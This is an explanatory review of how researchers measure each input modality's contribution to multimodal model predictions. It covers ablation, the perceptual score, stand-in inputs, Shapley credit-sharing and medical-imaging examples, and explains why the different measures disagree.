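# How much each input modality contributes to a multimodal model's prediction, and why the measurements disagree

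## What it means for a modality to contribute to a prediction

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of data at once. Each kind, such as images, video, sound, text or tables of clinical values, is called a modality. A hospital model that takes a chest X-ray and the patient's notes and outputs "pneumonia" has two modalities. A doctor who doubts the answer will want to know which modality determined it. Modality attribution is the attempt to answer this question with numbers, such as 70% text and 30% image. Researchers compute these numbers in many ways, and two methods can give different dominant modalities for the same model.

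*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a pneumonia case in which a clinician finds no sign of the disease on the X-ray. The usual explanation tools treat the X-ray and the clinical notes separately. One produces a heatmap over the lungs, and the other highlights words in the notes such as "fatigue" and "common cold". A model that ignored the X-ray and had learned only which words tend to go with a pneumonia label could yield the same two explanations, even though each looks sensible by itself and together they suggest that the model used both inputs.

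The image can also dominate when it should not. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang et al., 2026) describes a classifier that predicts pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from a tube in the image, although the written report rules the condition out. In another patient, the image might rightly dominate because it shows the collapse, so a high share for one modality is not in itself a fault.

### From pixels and words to a score

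Many current multimodal models are language models with extra inputs. *OmniScope* (2026) describes one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, as a vision encoder, an audio encoder, a projector and a language model. The model divides every input into tokens, which are pieces of words in text and small square patches in an image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 14 by 14, becomes 256 tokens. The encoders turn images and audio into vectors, and the projector maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The tokens from all modalities then form one sequence.

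The language model is a transformer decoder, a stack of layers that each update the vector at every position in the sequence. In each layer, attention computes a set of weights for each position, covering itself and the positions before it, that sum to one. It then adds a weighted sum, Σ αₚvₚ, to that position's vector. Here αₚ is the weight on position p, and vₚ is a "value" vector that the layer computes from the vector at p.

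After its last layer, the model takes the dot product of the last position's vector x and a stored vector w(y) for each candidate y. The result is the candidate's raw score, or logit, ℓ(y) = w(y)·x. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, p(y) = exp ℓ(y) / Σ exp ℓ(c), where the sum runs over all candidates c. The candidates are possible next tokens in a chatbot and diseases in a diagnostic classifier.

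In this design, the vector at a text position no longer holds only text after the first layer, which causes trouble for nearly every method of attribution. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* that a position in the text the model has already generated may carry information about an earlier sound. How much the model uses information from text positions is therefore different from how much the text mattered.

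Multimodal models differ in where they fuse, or join, the modalities. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) defines early fusion as a single transformer taking raw image patches and text tokens from the start, with almost no parts reserved for one modality. In late fusion, separate components process each modality before the model combines them deeper in the network. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds mid-fusion, where encoders feed their features into the intermediate layers of a joint network.

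Papers use the labels "early fusion" and "late fusion" differently. An and colleagues classify LLaVA, an image encoder attached to a language model, as late fusion. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classifies the same model as early fusion and reserves the word "native" for models that embed raw patches directly. *Advancing medical imaging with language models* follows an older usage, in which late fusion means that the modalities are combined only at the final decision. When comparing results across papers, the architecture diagram is therefore a more reliable guide than the label.

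Attribution depends on where the model combines the modalities. If the final score is a sum, g(image) + h(text), each term gives one modality's contribution, once we choose what counts as zero. When the layers mix the modalities, the score can also contain an interaction, which no sum of separate effects can reproduce, and whoever measures the contributions has to decide how to credit it to the modalities.

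### Three questions under one word

An image's contribution can mean at least three things: how informative images are about the disease in the data, how much the trained model uses the image, or how much accuracy would fall without it. In *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) criticize existing approaches because they "conflate the notion of contribution itself". This criticism seems fair.

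Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give each question its own definition, by stating what it would take for an input to count as irrelevant. (They write about single input variables, but the definitions carry over to whole modalities.)

Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how informative an input X is about the answer Y in the data. It is zero exactly when X and Y are statistically independent. Conditional mutual information measures what X adds once the other inputs are known. Neither measure depends on a model. A model that computes a function f uses the image if changing only the image can change the output of f. Loss of accuracy is the lowest error rate that a given class of models can reach without the input minus the lowest it can reach with it.

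Three toy cases, adapted from Raskutti and colleagues, show how far apart answers about a modality's contribution can be. In each case, the image and the report are each reduced to a single number. In the first two, the report repeats the image's number, and that number is the correct prediction. In the third, the image and report are independent coin flips, and the correct prediction is whether they differ.

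| Case | Is the image informative alone? | Does it add to the report? | Does the model use it? | Best model retrained without it | Same model, image set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate inputs, model averages them | Yes | No | Yes | No loss | Output halves |
| Duplicate inputs, model copies the report | Yes | No | No | No loss | No change |
| Coin flips, model checks whether they differ | No | Yes | Yes | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |

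The two models with duplicate inputs have the same data and the same perfect accuracy, but one of them ignores the image. Their outputs differ only on mismatched pairs, which never occur in the data. For example, given an image of 2 and a report of 0, the averaging model outputs 1 and the copying model outputs 0. Finding out what a model uses may therefore require testing it on inputs unlike any it was built for, and the use of such inputs is a standing objection to much of the field's work.

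The last two columns of the table also differ, though people often confuse them. Retraining without an input is known as LOCO, for "leave one covariate out", which *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) treats as a separate family of methods. Blanking an input instead tests the finished model without retraining it. *Lluna* (2026) computes modality scores on a fixed model and states that they measure that model's use of a modality, not the effect of retraining without it.

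The loss after retraining also depends on what the class of models can learn. Suppose the right answer is the square of the number in the image, and the report states that square. A linear model does perfectly with the report and badly without it, because it can't square the number itself. The report therefore looks indispensable, even though the image contains everything needed.

Comparing a text-only model with a multimodal one and crediting the difference to the images does not help much either. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*, note that adding a vision component also adds trainable parameters, which can raise accuracy even when the visual input is irrelevant. They define modality contribution in terms of use, as the extent to which a modality influences the model's predictions. Most methods described as measuring "modality contribution" are meant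 to measure this influence, though they do not always do so.

The right question depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) made this argument for attribution in general. It compared credit-risk modelling with biological discovery and found that a different choice worked better for each.

### Why people measure it

One reason is to catch shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the right answer in the training data but aren't evidence for it, such as the tube in the pneumothorax case. Another is to find models that ignore an input altogether, which Sim and colleagues call modality collapse. Both problems affect safety in medicine, since a doctor may treat the model's answer as a second reading of the scan when the model used only the notes. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that several leading models,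 tested without the image, still scored well above chance on medical questions that clinicians had agreed require it.

The remaining reason is that a high score on a test of visual understanding is weak evidence of that understanding if a model can answer many of the questions from their wording. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that frontier models keep most of their accuracy on widely used visual benchmarks without the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) makes a similar point about pooled accuracy on chest X-ray questions, and separately scores the questions that do need the image.

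A model that can guess the answer without the image may still use the image when it is there. High accuracy without the image shows that a benchmark's questions give away their answers, but a hospital can't use it to determine what the model did with a particular patient's scan.

### The choices inside a measurement

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution narrowly, as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the parts of the input. It concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Earlier, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods can be described by three choices: how to remove an input, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise each input's influence. For whole modalities, it helps to distinguish six factors: the quantity scored, the stand-in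 for an absent input, the rule for sharing credit, the signal read, the step from tokens to a modality, and the data. Each can change the answer, as some invented numbers for the pneumonia model show.

How much a modality contributes depends on which quantity is scored. Suppose that blanking the X-ray lowers the logit of every disease by 3, while deleting the notes lowers only the logit for pneumonia, by 1. The X-ray then contributes three times as much as the notes to the pneumonia logit but nothing to the probability of pneumonia, because softmax probabilities don't change when all the logits shift by the same amount. For this reason, Hasić and colleagues score the log-odds of the predicted class against all the others. A method could also score the loss, which would measure how much a modality helps the model towards the correct answer, even if the model predicted something else.

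Blanking the X-ray, like most methods, requires putting something in its place. This could be a black rectangle, the average of all X-rays or a healthy person's X-ray. A black rectangle may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A healthy X-ray is evidence against pneumonia, so using it compares the patient's image with evidence of health rather than with a lack of evidence. Cascone and colleagues add that the effect of removing an input combines the loss of its evidence with any compensation from the remaining inputs.

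The share of credit each input gets also depends on how the credit is divided, even when the model and its outputs stay the same. Suppose the logit is 0 with neither input, 4 with the X-ray alone, 3 with the notes alone, and 4 with both. Removing the X-ray when both are present lowers the logit by 1, and removing the notes doesn't change it, so the X-ray gets 100% of the credit. Adding each input on its own raises the logit by 4 for the X-ray and 3 for the notes, so the X-ray gets 57%. The Shapley value, an input's average effect over all the orders in which the inputs can be added, is 2.5 for the X-ray and 1.5 for the notes, so the X-ray gets about 63%.

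These methods all measure contribution by changes in the output. Others use values from inside the network, either attention weights or gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input. Their results can differ from those obtained by removing part of the input. Agarwal gives the example of an image region that receives high attention even though masking it would not change the prediction.

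Methods that score single tokens must still combine the scores into one number per modality, and the result can depend on how many tokens each modality has. If 256 image patches score 0.02 each and 30 word tokens score 0.1 each, the sums are about 5.1 and 3, so the image contributes more. If the scores are averaged instead, the text contributes five times as much as the image. The result also depends on how the method treats signs. Scores for patches that raise the predicted probability of pneumonia and patches that lower it cancel in a plain sum, but both add to the total in a sum of absolute values.

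Finally, a modality's measured contribution depends on the data used to measure it. Covert and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern a model's behaviour across a dataset. If the patients' notes in a dataset already name the disease, any model that reads notes will tend to look text-driven. Averaging across a dataset can also hide differences between patients. A model that relies on the X-ray alone for half its patients and on the notes alone for the rest can get the same 50:50 score as one that weighs both for every patient.

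## Removing a modality and measuring what changes

Ablation is the most direct way to test whether a trained model uses a modality. It involves running the model on an example, running it again with that modality replaced by a stand-in, and comparing the results.

Researchers compare a model's answers with and without a modality in two ways. Some check both answers against the correct one and report how much accuracy falls over a dataset. Others compare the two outputs with each other, which works even when nobody knows the correct answer. Covert and colleagues' survey of removal methods also distinguishes a modality's influence on a model's performance from its influence on the model's output.

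### How much accuracy falls

For a model that takes images and text, the accuracy-based importance of vision is

V = Acc(vision, text) − Acc(∅, text),

where Acc is the fraction of examples the model gets right and ∅ marks the missing image. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly with their images and 45% without them has a V of 25 percentage points. The importance of text is the same difference with the text missing.

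Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, built a standard measure on this difference. They remove an image by swapping in the image from another, randomly chosen test example. For an example x with correct answer y, the perceptual score of modality M is

P(M) = 1[f(x) = y] − Eⱼ 1[f(x with M taken from example j) = y].

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and Eⱼ averages over the random choice of j. Gat and colleagues use five replacements per example. If the model is right with the original image and with two of the five replacements, the example scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The score is negative when the model does better with the replacements than with the original.

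They then average over the dataset and divide by a constant Z, which they set in one of two ways. Task normalisation sets Z to one minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which is the most that any model could gain over that baseline. Model normalisation sets Z to the model's own accuracy, so the score becomes the fraction of its accuracy that the model loses.

LXMERT, an early image-and-text transformer, scored 68.97% on VQAv2, a large collection of questions about photographs. Accuracy fell to 36.46% with swapped images and 27.41% with swapped questions, so the raw scores are 32.51 points for the image and 41.56 for the question. Always giving the most common answer scores 31.42%, so task normalisation divides each raw score by the remaining 68.58 points, which gives 47% for the image and 61% for the question. Either swap also destroys whatever the model gets from combining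 the two inputs, so these percentages add up to more than 100% and are not modality shares.

The choice of Z can reverse a ranking. Gat and colleagues compared LXMERT with three other models, including LMH, which was designed to avoid guessing answers from the wording of questions. LMH had the lowest image score of the four under task normalisation (39%) and the highest under model normalisation (49%). It was also the least accurate, at 54%, and only model normalisation corrects for that.

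Researchers have used the perceptual score to find shortcuts in models. CSS was the most accurate model tested on VQA-CP, a version of the dataset in which the common answers differ between training and testing. But on yes/no questions it scored 83.11% with the right images and 82.52% with random ones. Gat and colleagues suspected that the extra training examples generated for CSS had simply changed the balance of "yes" and "no" answers. When they gave another model, LMH, the same balance without altering any image or question, its accuracy rose from 52% to within half a percentage point of CSS's 58%.

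*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) points out that the perceptual score measures only what a modality adds when all the others are present, which matters when modalities carry overlapping information.

### How much the output changes

Gapp, Tappeiner and colleagues (2025), in *What are You Looking at?*, measure changes in the output of medical models and ignore whether the predictions are right. They split each modality into parts, such as image patches, single words or entries in a table of patient data. They mask one part at a time and record how far the output moves. For modality i,

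dᵢ = average over patients of Σₗ |p₀ − pᵢₗ|, and mᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + … + dₙ).

The vector p₀ contains the model's outputs for the intact input, and pᵢₗ contains its outputs with part l of modality i masked. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all outputs. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. If masking the image patches changes the outputs by 0.6 in total and masking the words changes them by 0.2, the image's share is 75%.

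Gapp and colleagues applied the method to three datasets: chest X-rays with written reports, retina photographs with patient data, and head-and-neck CT scans with patient data. The first two tasks were to identify diseases, and the third was to predict how long a patient would go without a relapse. Each model joined an image network (ResNet or ViT) to a language model (LLaMA II) or a small general-purpose network (MLP).

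| Model | Chest X-ray : report | Retina photo : patient data | CT scan : patient data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet + LLaMA II | 18 : 82 | – | – |
| ViT + LLaMA II | 13 : 87 | – | – |
| ResNet + MLP | 59 : 41 | 92 : 8 | 65 : 35 |
| ViT + MLP | 2 : 98 | 67 : 33 | 0 : 100 |

On the same chest X-rays and reports, the image's share ranges from 2% to 59% depending on the model. Gapp and colleagues suggest that the modality with the larger share also tends to predict better by itself. The CT data contain an exception. A ViT trained on the scans alone put 68% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order of relapse, compared with 57% for an MLP trained on the patient data alone. The combined ViT + MLP model reached 61% using only the patient data, the less informative modality.

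The shares also depend on the size of the parts. The 59:41 result comes from dividing each X-ray into 196 patches and each report into single words. When Gapp and colleagues divided both into 16 parts, the ratio for the same model and data was 24:76, and the dominant modality changed from the image to the text. This result, reported in their appendix, contradicts their statement in the main text that larger patches make no substantial difference. One likely reason for the change is that the method adds absolute changes. If one patch raises an output and its neighbour lowers it, the two effects cancel when a single mask covers both patches, but add up when each has its own mask.

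Adding up the changes in every output can also hide which words most affected the diagnosis. One patient's X-ray showed a catheter, and the model correctly predicted "support devices". Of all the words in the report, "catheter" had the largest effect on that prediction but the smallest average effect across all 14 possible findings. The words "no" and "acute" had the largest average effect.

### Why two early studies disagreed

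In 2021, two groups used ablation to find out which modality image-and-text models relied on, and they seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Gat and colleagues found that the question usually mattered more than the image. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, found that removing images did much more damage than removing text. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, pointed out the contradiction and noted that the two studies had only LXMERT in common. (Anette Frank, who wrote *MM-SHAP* with Letitia Parcalabescu, is not the Stella Frank of the 2021 study.)

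Stella Frank's group tested five models on photographs with captions. In one test, they hid a phrase of the caption, such as "girl", and had the model predict the missing words with and without the photograph. They measured the loss in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct word, so a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. In the other test, they hid a region of the photograph and had the model predict what kind of object was there, with and without the caption. They scored this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from a set of target probabilities. Removing the photograph made word prediction up to 25% worse, while removing the caption made object prediction 1–10% worse. The drop in object prediction was smallest for LXMERT.

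| | Gat and colleagues | Frank and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question about an image | Predict hidden words from the image, and hidden image regions from the caption |
| Score | Accuracy | Loss in bits for words, Kullback–Leibler divergence for regions |
| Removal | Swap in another example's image or question | Average image features, or blank markers in place of words |
| LXMERT | Official version | Version retrained on a different set of captions |
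| Finding | Text matters more | Vision matters more |

The two studies therefore measured different things. Gat and colleagues removed each modality in turn from a single task. Frank and colleagues compared the effect of removing images on one task with the effect of removing text on another, and in both tasks the model still had plenty of context in the modality it had to predict. They concluded only that the models used vision to predict language more than they used language to predict vision. Such a model could still depend more on the question than on the image when answering questions about images. Both groups tested LXMERT, but with different weights.

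Frank and colleagues also found a likely cause for the weak effect of captions. The models had been trained to predict object labels produced by an automatic detector. On a subset where the researchers could check these labels against human ones, the detector's first choice was right only 38% of the time. The word "girl" in a caption does little to help a model predict a label that is often wrong. Captions still made almost no difference when the researchers scored the models against the human labels, which fits the idea that the models had learned in training not to use captions.

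Parcalabescu and Frank attributed the disagreement to scores that depend on performance, and agreed that LXMERT relies more on vision. Their own measure, which uses Shapley values, gave text an average share of 42% when LXMERT judged whether images and captions match. The same measure gave text 51.5% on VQAv2, the dataset where Gat's group had found more reliance on text. This suggests that the task explains at least part of the disagreement.

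### What accuracy can't detect

One of Parcalabescu and Frank's two objections to accuracy-based scores is that they don't measure a modality's contribution when the prediction is wrong anyway. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, and a model reports pneumonia whenever its probability is above 0.5. The probability is 0.45 with the X-ray and the notes, and 0.05 with the notes alone. The model misses the disease both times, so V = 0 − 0 = 0, although the X-ray raised the probability by 0.40. V is also zero if removing the X-ray lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55, because the model is right both times.

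*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested three models with and without images, and on one task all three scored 0% in both conditions. The models may have ignored the images or misread them, and the accuracy difference is zero in either case.

The other objection concerns tasks in which the model must decide whether an image and a caption match. If a perfect model is tested on 200 pairs, half of which match, removing the images makes it answer "no match" every time, because nothing is left to match the captions.

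| Pairs | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 matching | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 100 mismatched | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| All 200 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

The model compared the image with the caption in every pair, but the image's measured contribution is zero for the mismatched ones. The overall score therefore depends on the proportion of mismatched pairs. If 180 of the 200 pairs were mismatched, V would fall to 10 points with no change in the model. Replacing the image with a random one doesn't fix this, because a random image doesn't match the caption either.

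Measuring the change in output instead of accuracy does not fully solve this problem. Suppose the model gives a photograph of a dog a 2% chance of matching the caption "a cat", and a blank image a 1% chance. Replacing the photograph with the blank image barely changes the output. The problem is that this removes the whole image at once. Masking only the dog might raise the probability of a match, which would show that the model had used that part of the image.

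Both objections apply only if the aim is to find out what the model uses. Accuracy loss is the right measure of how much the model needs a modality in practice. Suppose a hospital's X-rays sometimes fail to upload, and the model then answers from the notes alone. If V is 10 points, the hospital can expect ten more wrong answers for every hundred failed uploads. The patient whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.45 would have got the same wrong answer with or without the X-ray, so it made no practical difference for that patient. V applies only to the current model and to the way the system fills in the missing image. A hospital that wanted to stop taking X-rays altogether would need to know how well a model retrained without them performs.

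Models can rank differently on how much they use their inputs and how much they need them to answer correctly. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Perception-Decision Misalignment in Omni-LLMs via Modality Subspace Activation* (2026) tested several models that take sound, video and text. MiniCPM-4.5's outputs reacted most strongly to disturbed inputs, as measured by a sensitivity score, but Interactive-Omni-4B lost more accuracy under the same disturbances, about 11%.

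### Current models without their images

Most recent tests on large models measure accuracy, so they show more about how much a modality is needed than about how much it is used. The results vary greatly by benchmark. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial and open models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten datasets with and without images. Average accuracy rose from 12% without the image to 89% with it on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but only from 41% to 43% on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions.

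The second result does not show that images are useless for those medical questions, because *MIRAGE* found a much larger gain on the same benchmark, MedXpertQA-MM. By its counts, GPT-5.1 scored about 44% without images and 65.5% with them, a gain of 22 points, whereas Ahmed and colleagues found an average gain of one or two. The studies tested different models, and *MIRAGE* let its models reason at length, while Ahmed and colleagues cut most answers off at 128 tokens. They warn that this limit truncated long answers, and that GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images. A model that can't finish its reasoning may get a question wrong with or without the image, which is a form of Parcalabescu and Frank's first objection.

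Guessing also complicates these comparisons. *MIRAGE* divides accuracy without images by accuracy with them, and reports that four leading models of 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks. For GPT-5.1 on MedXpertQA-MM, the ratio is 67%. The questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers the ratio to about 53%.

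The same caution applies to the cleaning method that *MIRAGE* proposes, which discards every question that at least one tested model answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Three models guessing independently at random would remove 49% of five-option questions. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models and flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% expected from random guessing.

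When a benchmark's answers are hard to guess, accuracy without images falls close to zero. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that open models answered 40–69% of its basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. Guessing succeeds much more often when a question offers only two answers. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reduced every question in their main study to two options, so guessing alone would score 50%. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), several models answered "no" to every yes/no question without the image, and still scored 50% because half of the correct answers were "no". Even a model that depends entirely on the image can therefore lose at most about 50 points on such a test.

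The measured accuracy loss also depends on how a model responds when it detects that the image is missing. In *MIRAGE*, GPT-5.1 did worse on three benchmarks when the researchers told it there was no image and asked for a guess than when they left the image out without comment. Telling the model therefore makes the image look more important. Refusals can also make the image look more important. *Seeing Is Solving* gave six models 376 mathematics problems that can't be solved without their figures, and without the figures the models overwhelmingly refused to answer. Suppose two models both score 80% on four-option questions with the image. Without it, one refuses to answer and scores 0%, a loss of 80 points, while the other guesses and scores 25%, a loss of 55. Their losses differ even if they use the image in the same way when they have it.

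## What stands in for the missing modality

Most networks can't run with part of their input missing, so removing an image usually means replacing it with something else. "Without the image" can therefore describe different experiments. Kang and colleagues left the image out for models that accept text alone, but gave a uniform grey image to eight models that require one. The "no image" test in *Seeing without Looking* used a black image throughout, for the same reason. The choice of replacement matters because a modality's contribution is the difference between two outputs, one of which depends on the replacement.

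### One model, two rankings

Suppose a model computes its logit for pneumonia as 10 × opacity + 3 × symptoms. Opacity is how white the lungs look on the X-ray, and symptoms is how strongly the notes suggest pneumonia, both scored from 0 to 1. A patient with an opacity of 0.6 and a symptom score of 0.9 gets a logit of 6 + 2.7 = 8.7.

| Stand-in | Its opacity and symptom score | Drop without X-ray | Drop without notes | Image : text |
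|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image, empty notes | 0 and 0 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 69 : 31 |
| Average X-ray, average notes | 0.5 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 32 : 68 |

The dominant modality changes from the image to the text, although the model, the patient and the scoring stay the same. The model only adds two terms, so the reversal does not come from an interaction between the modalities.

Both rankings are correct. Everyone's lungs look partly white on an X-ray, so most of the 6 points come from something this patient shares with other patients. A doctor who wants to know why this patient scored higher than most needs the comparison with the average, while an engineer whose system substitutes a black image when an upload fails needs the comparison with black.

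### The question behind each stand-in

| Stand-in for the X-ray | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Black image (or silence, for sound) | How does the output differ from the output for a black image? |
| Mask token, a marker meaning "hidden" | What does the X-ray add, if training taught the model what the marker means? |
| Nothing, with the image's tokens deleted | What does the model do with the notes alone? |
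| Average of all X-rays | What difference do this X-ray's unusual features make? |
| One other patient's X-ray | Does the output depend on this X-ray, or would another do as well? |
| Many X-rays from a background set | How does the output differ from the average output for these notes with a random X-ray? |
| X-rays that fit the notes | What does the X-ray add to what the notes already imply? |
| Generated X-ray and notes that change the diagnosis | Which modality separates this patient from a similar one with a different prediction? |

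*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists most of these options as used by existing methods. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes three general forms. If x is the input that stays and r is the stand-in, a method can use

- a single fixed r, which gives f(x, r);
- the average of f(x, r) over values of r from the whole dataset, whatever x is (the marginal distribution);
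- the average of f(x, r) over values of r that occur together with x (the conditional distribution).

The last two can give opposite results. Recall the model that copies a number from the report and ignores the image, which always shows the same number as the report. Suppose we remove the report and keep an image of 2. If we draw stand-in reports from the whole dataset, the output varies with the report drawn, so the image appears useless. If we draw only from reports that occur with an image of 2, they all contain 2, so the output is still correct and the image appears sufficient, although the model never uses it. Results from conditional stand-ins therefore depend on both what the model uses and what its inputs reveal about each other.

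Marginal stand-ins avoid this problem, but they pair images with reports that don't belong to them. Conditional stand-ins keep the pairs realistic, but someone has to estimate which X-rays could accompany a given set of notes, and errors in that estimate affect the result. Covert and colleagues approximated the conditional average by training a second model, which saw only some of the inputs, to match the original model's predictions.

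### When the model reacts to the stand-in

An image classifier can treat a blacked-out area as evidence for a class. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small patches of photographs before giving them to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Its predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle". When they blacked out patches at random in a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 classified it as a crossword puzzle, probably because the scattered black squares looked like one.

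Jain and colleagues also used LIME, a method that finds the important regions of an image by masking many combinations of them, and repeated it with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the regions that LIME ranked highest with one colour matched those for another hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. They avoided the problem in vision transformers by deleting the tokens for the masked patches, so the input contained no black squares.

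However, deleting every image token may not be neutral. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that choose actions for a simulated car use the camera image. They changed only the image and recorded how often the chosen action changed.

| Model | Grey image | Random pixels | No image | Frame from another traffic scenario |
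|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | 10% | – | 90% | – |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 78% | 91% | 78% | 52% |

SmolVLM seems to ignore the image when tested with a grey replacement, but to depend on it heavily when tested with no image. Its action depended far more on whether there was an image than on what the image showed. MiniCPM-V-4.5 output "slow" for 142 of the 144 real frames and "stop" whenever the image was grey, noise or missing. It depends on the camera more than Qwen does by the grey-image test, but hardly at all by the other-scenario test.

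Qwen's 60% figure doesn't show that the model ignored the camera on the other 40% of frames. Qwen chose "stop" whenever it had no real image, so its action stayed the same only on the 57 of 144 frames where it had also chosen "stop" with the real image. It may have stopped on those frames because it saw an obstacle.

De Curtò and colleagues also gave each model the same frame twice, because some models answer differently each time. Kimi-K3 changed its action on 79% of frames when the image was identical and on 77% when the image was grey, so the 77% figure alone doesn't show that its actions depend on the image.

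Language models can also detect and report a blank image. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, gave nine models 1,000 questions about photographs, then replaced the photographs with black images or random noise. With black images, two versions of Qwen2.5-VL invented answers at similar rates, 46% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 40% for the 72-billion one. With noise, the rates were 68% and 9% respectively. A comparison of the two models would therefore depend on which replacement is used.

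In 93–98% of cases, the newer Qwen3-VL models output a refusal or a statement that the image was black. Hong and Quan measure dependence on the image by how much the model's output probabilities change, so refusals inflate this score, just as they inflate the measured loss of accuracy.

Substituting a real X-ray from another patient avoids giving the model a blank image, but the substitute carries its own evidence. A healthy X-ray, for example, is evidence against pneumonia. The substitute may also contradict the notes, such as by showing a pacemaker when the notes rule one out. If the model never saw such contradictions in training, its response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary patients. Averaging over many substitutes makes the result depend less on any one of them, but every one can still conflict with the notes.

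### Silence and white noise

Silence is a natural choice for removing sound, but some models respond to it unexpectedly. Cascone and colleagues had nine audio-visual models write captions for videos. They kept each caption fixed, replaced the sound with silence, and measured how the logits changed for words naming a sound, such as "crying", or its source, such as "baby".

When silence replaced the sound of a crying baby, the logit of "crying" rose on average in both MiniCPM-o models, although one would expect it to fall. The logit for words naming the source also rose. Cascone and colleagues repeated the test on these two models with quiet white noise instead of silence.

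| Model and words | Change in logit with silence | Change in logit with white noise |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, source of the sound | +0.32 | +0.57 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, the sound itself | +0.59 | +0.15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, source of the sound | +1.20 | −2.15 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5, the sound itself | +2.98 | +3.54 |

In MiniCPM-o 4.5, the sound appears to count against "baby" and similar words when we replace it with silence, and in their favour when we replace it with noise. The 95% confidence interval for the silence effect on these words includes zero, but the other three increases under silence are statistically distinguishable from zero.

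Cascone and colleagues traced the logits back through the network and found that replacing the audio with silence reduced its direct contribution but increased contributions from elsewhere by more. The results above therefore don't show that hearing a cry made the models less likely to write "crying". The researchers conclude that neither silence nor white noise is a neutral way to remove sound from these models.

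Obscuring both modalities, with silence and black frames, had an even larger effect, raising the median logit in MiniCPM-o 4.5 from 106.75 to 129.38. A method that uses this input as its baseline would typically give sound and video a negative total contribution to words the model chose when it had both. Part of the rise may be harmless, since adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

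When every modality is missing, some methods assign an output directly instead of using obscured inputs. *Lluna* uses zero when the model predicts a number, and equal probabilities when it chooses between classes. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) uses an output the model has learned for the case of no input.

The choice of starting point determines the total credit to be divided among the modalities. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of pneumonia, and 5% of all patients have it. If the starting point is equal probabilities for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the inputs have not changed the probability. If the starting point is a learned value of 5%, the inputs have raised the probability by 45 percentage points.

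### Credit for a scan nobody took

Hospital data is often missing modalities before anyone tries to explain a prediction. The prediction system then has its own stand-in for the missing data, and the attribution method may use a different one. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) shows that this mismatch can give credit to tests the patient never had, which Kamalov calls phantom attribution.

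The study used records of 307 people with mild cognitive impairment to predict who would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. All had complete data, which included MRI scans, PET scans for amyloid (a protein that builds up in the brain), spinal fluid tests and genetic tests. Kamalov hid every combination of these four modalities and computed Shapley values for all the modalities in the model. The phantom share is

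(sum of |φₖ| over the hidden modalities) / (sum of |φₖ| over all modalities),

where φₖ is the contribution assigned to modality k. Kamalov compared five ways of handling the missing data and two reference values for the attribution. One reference was an average patient, and the other was a background sample of real patients.

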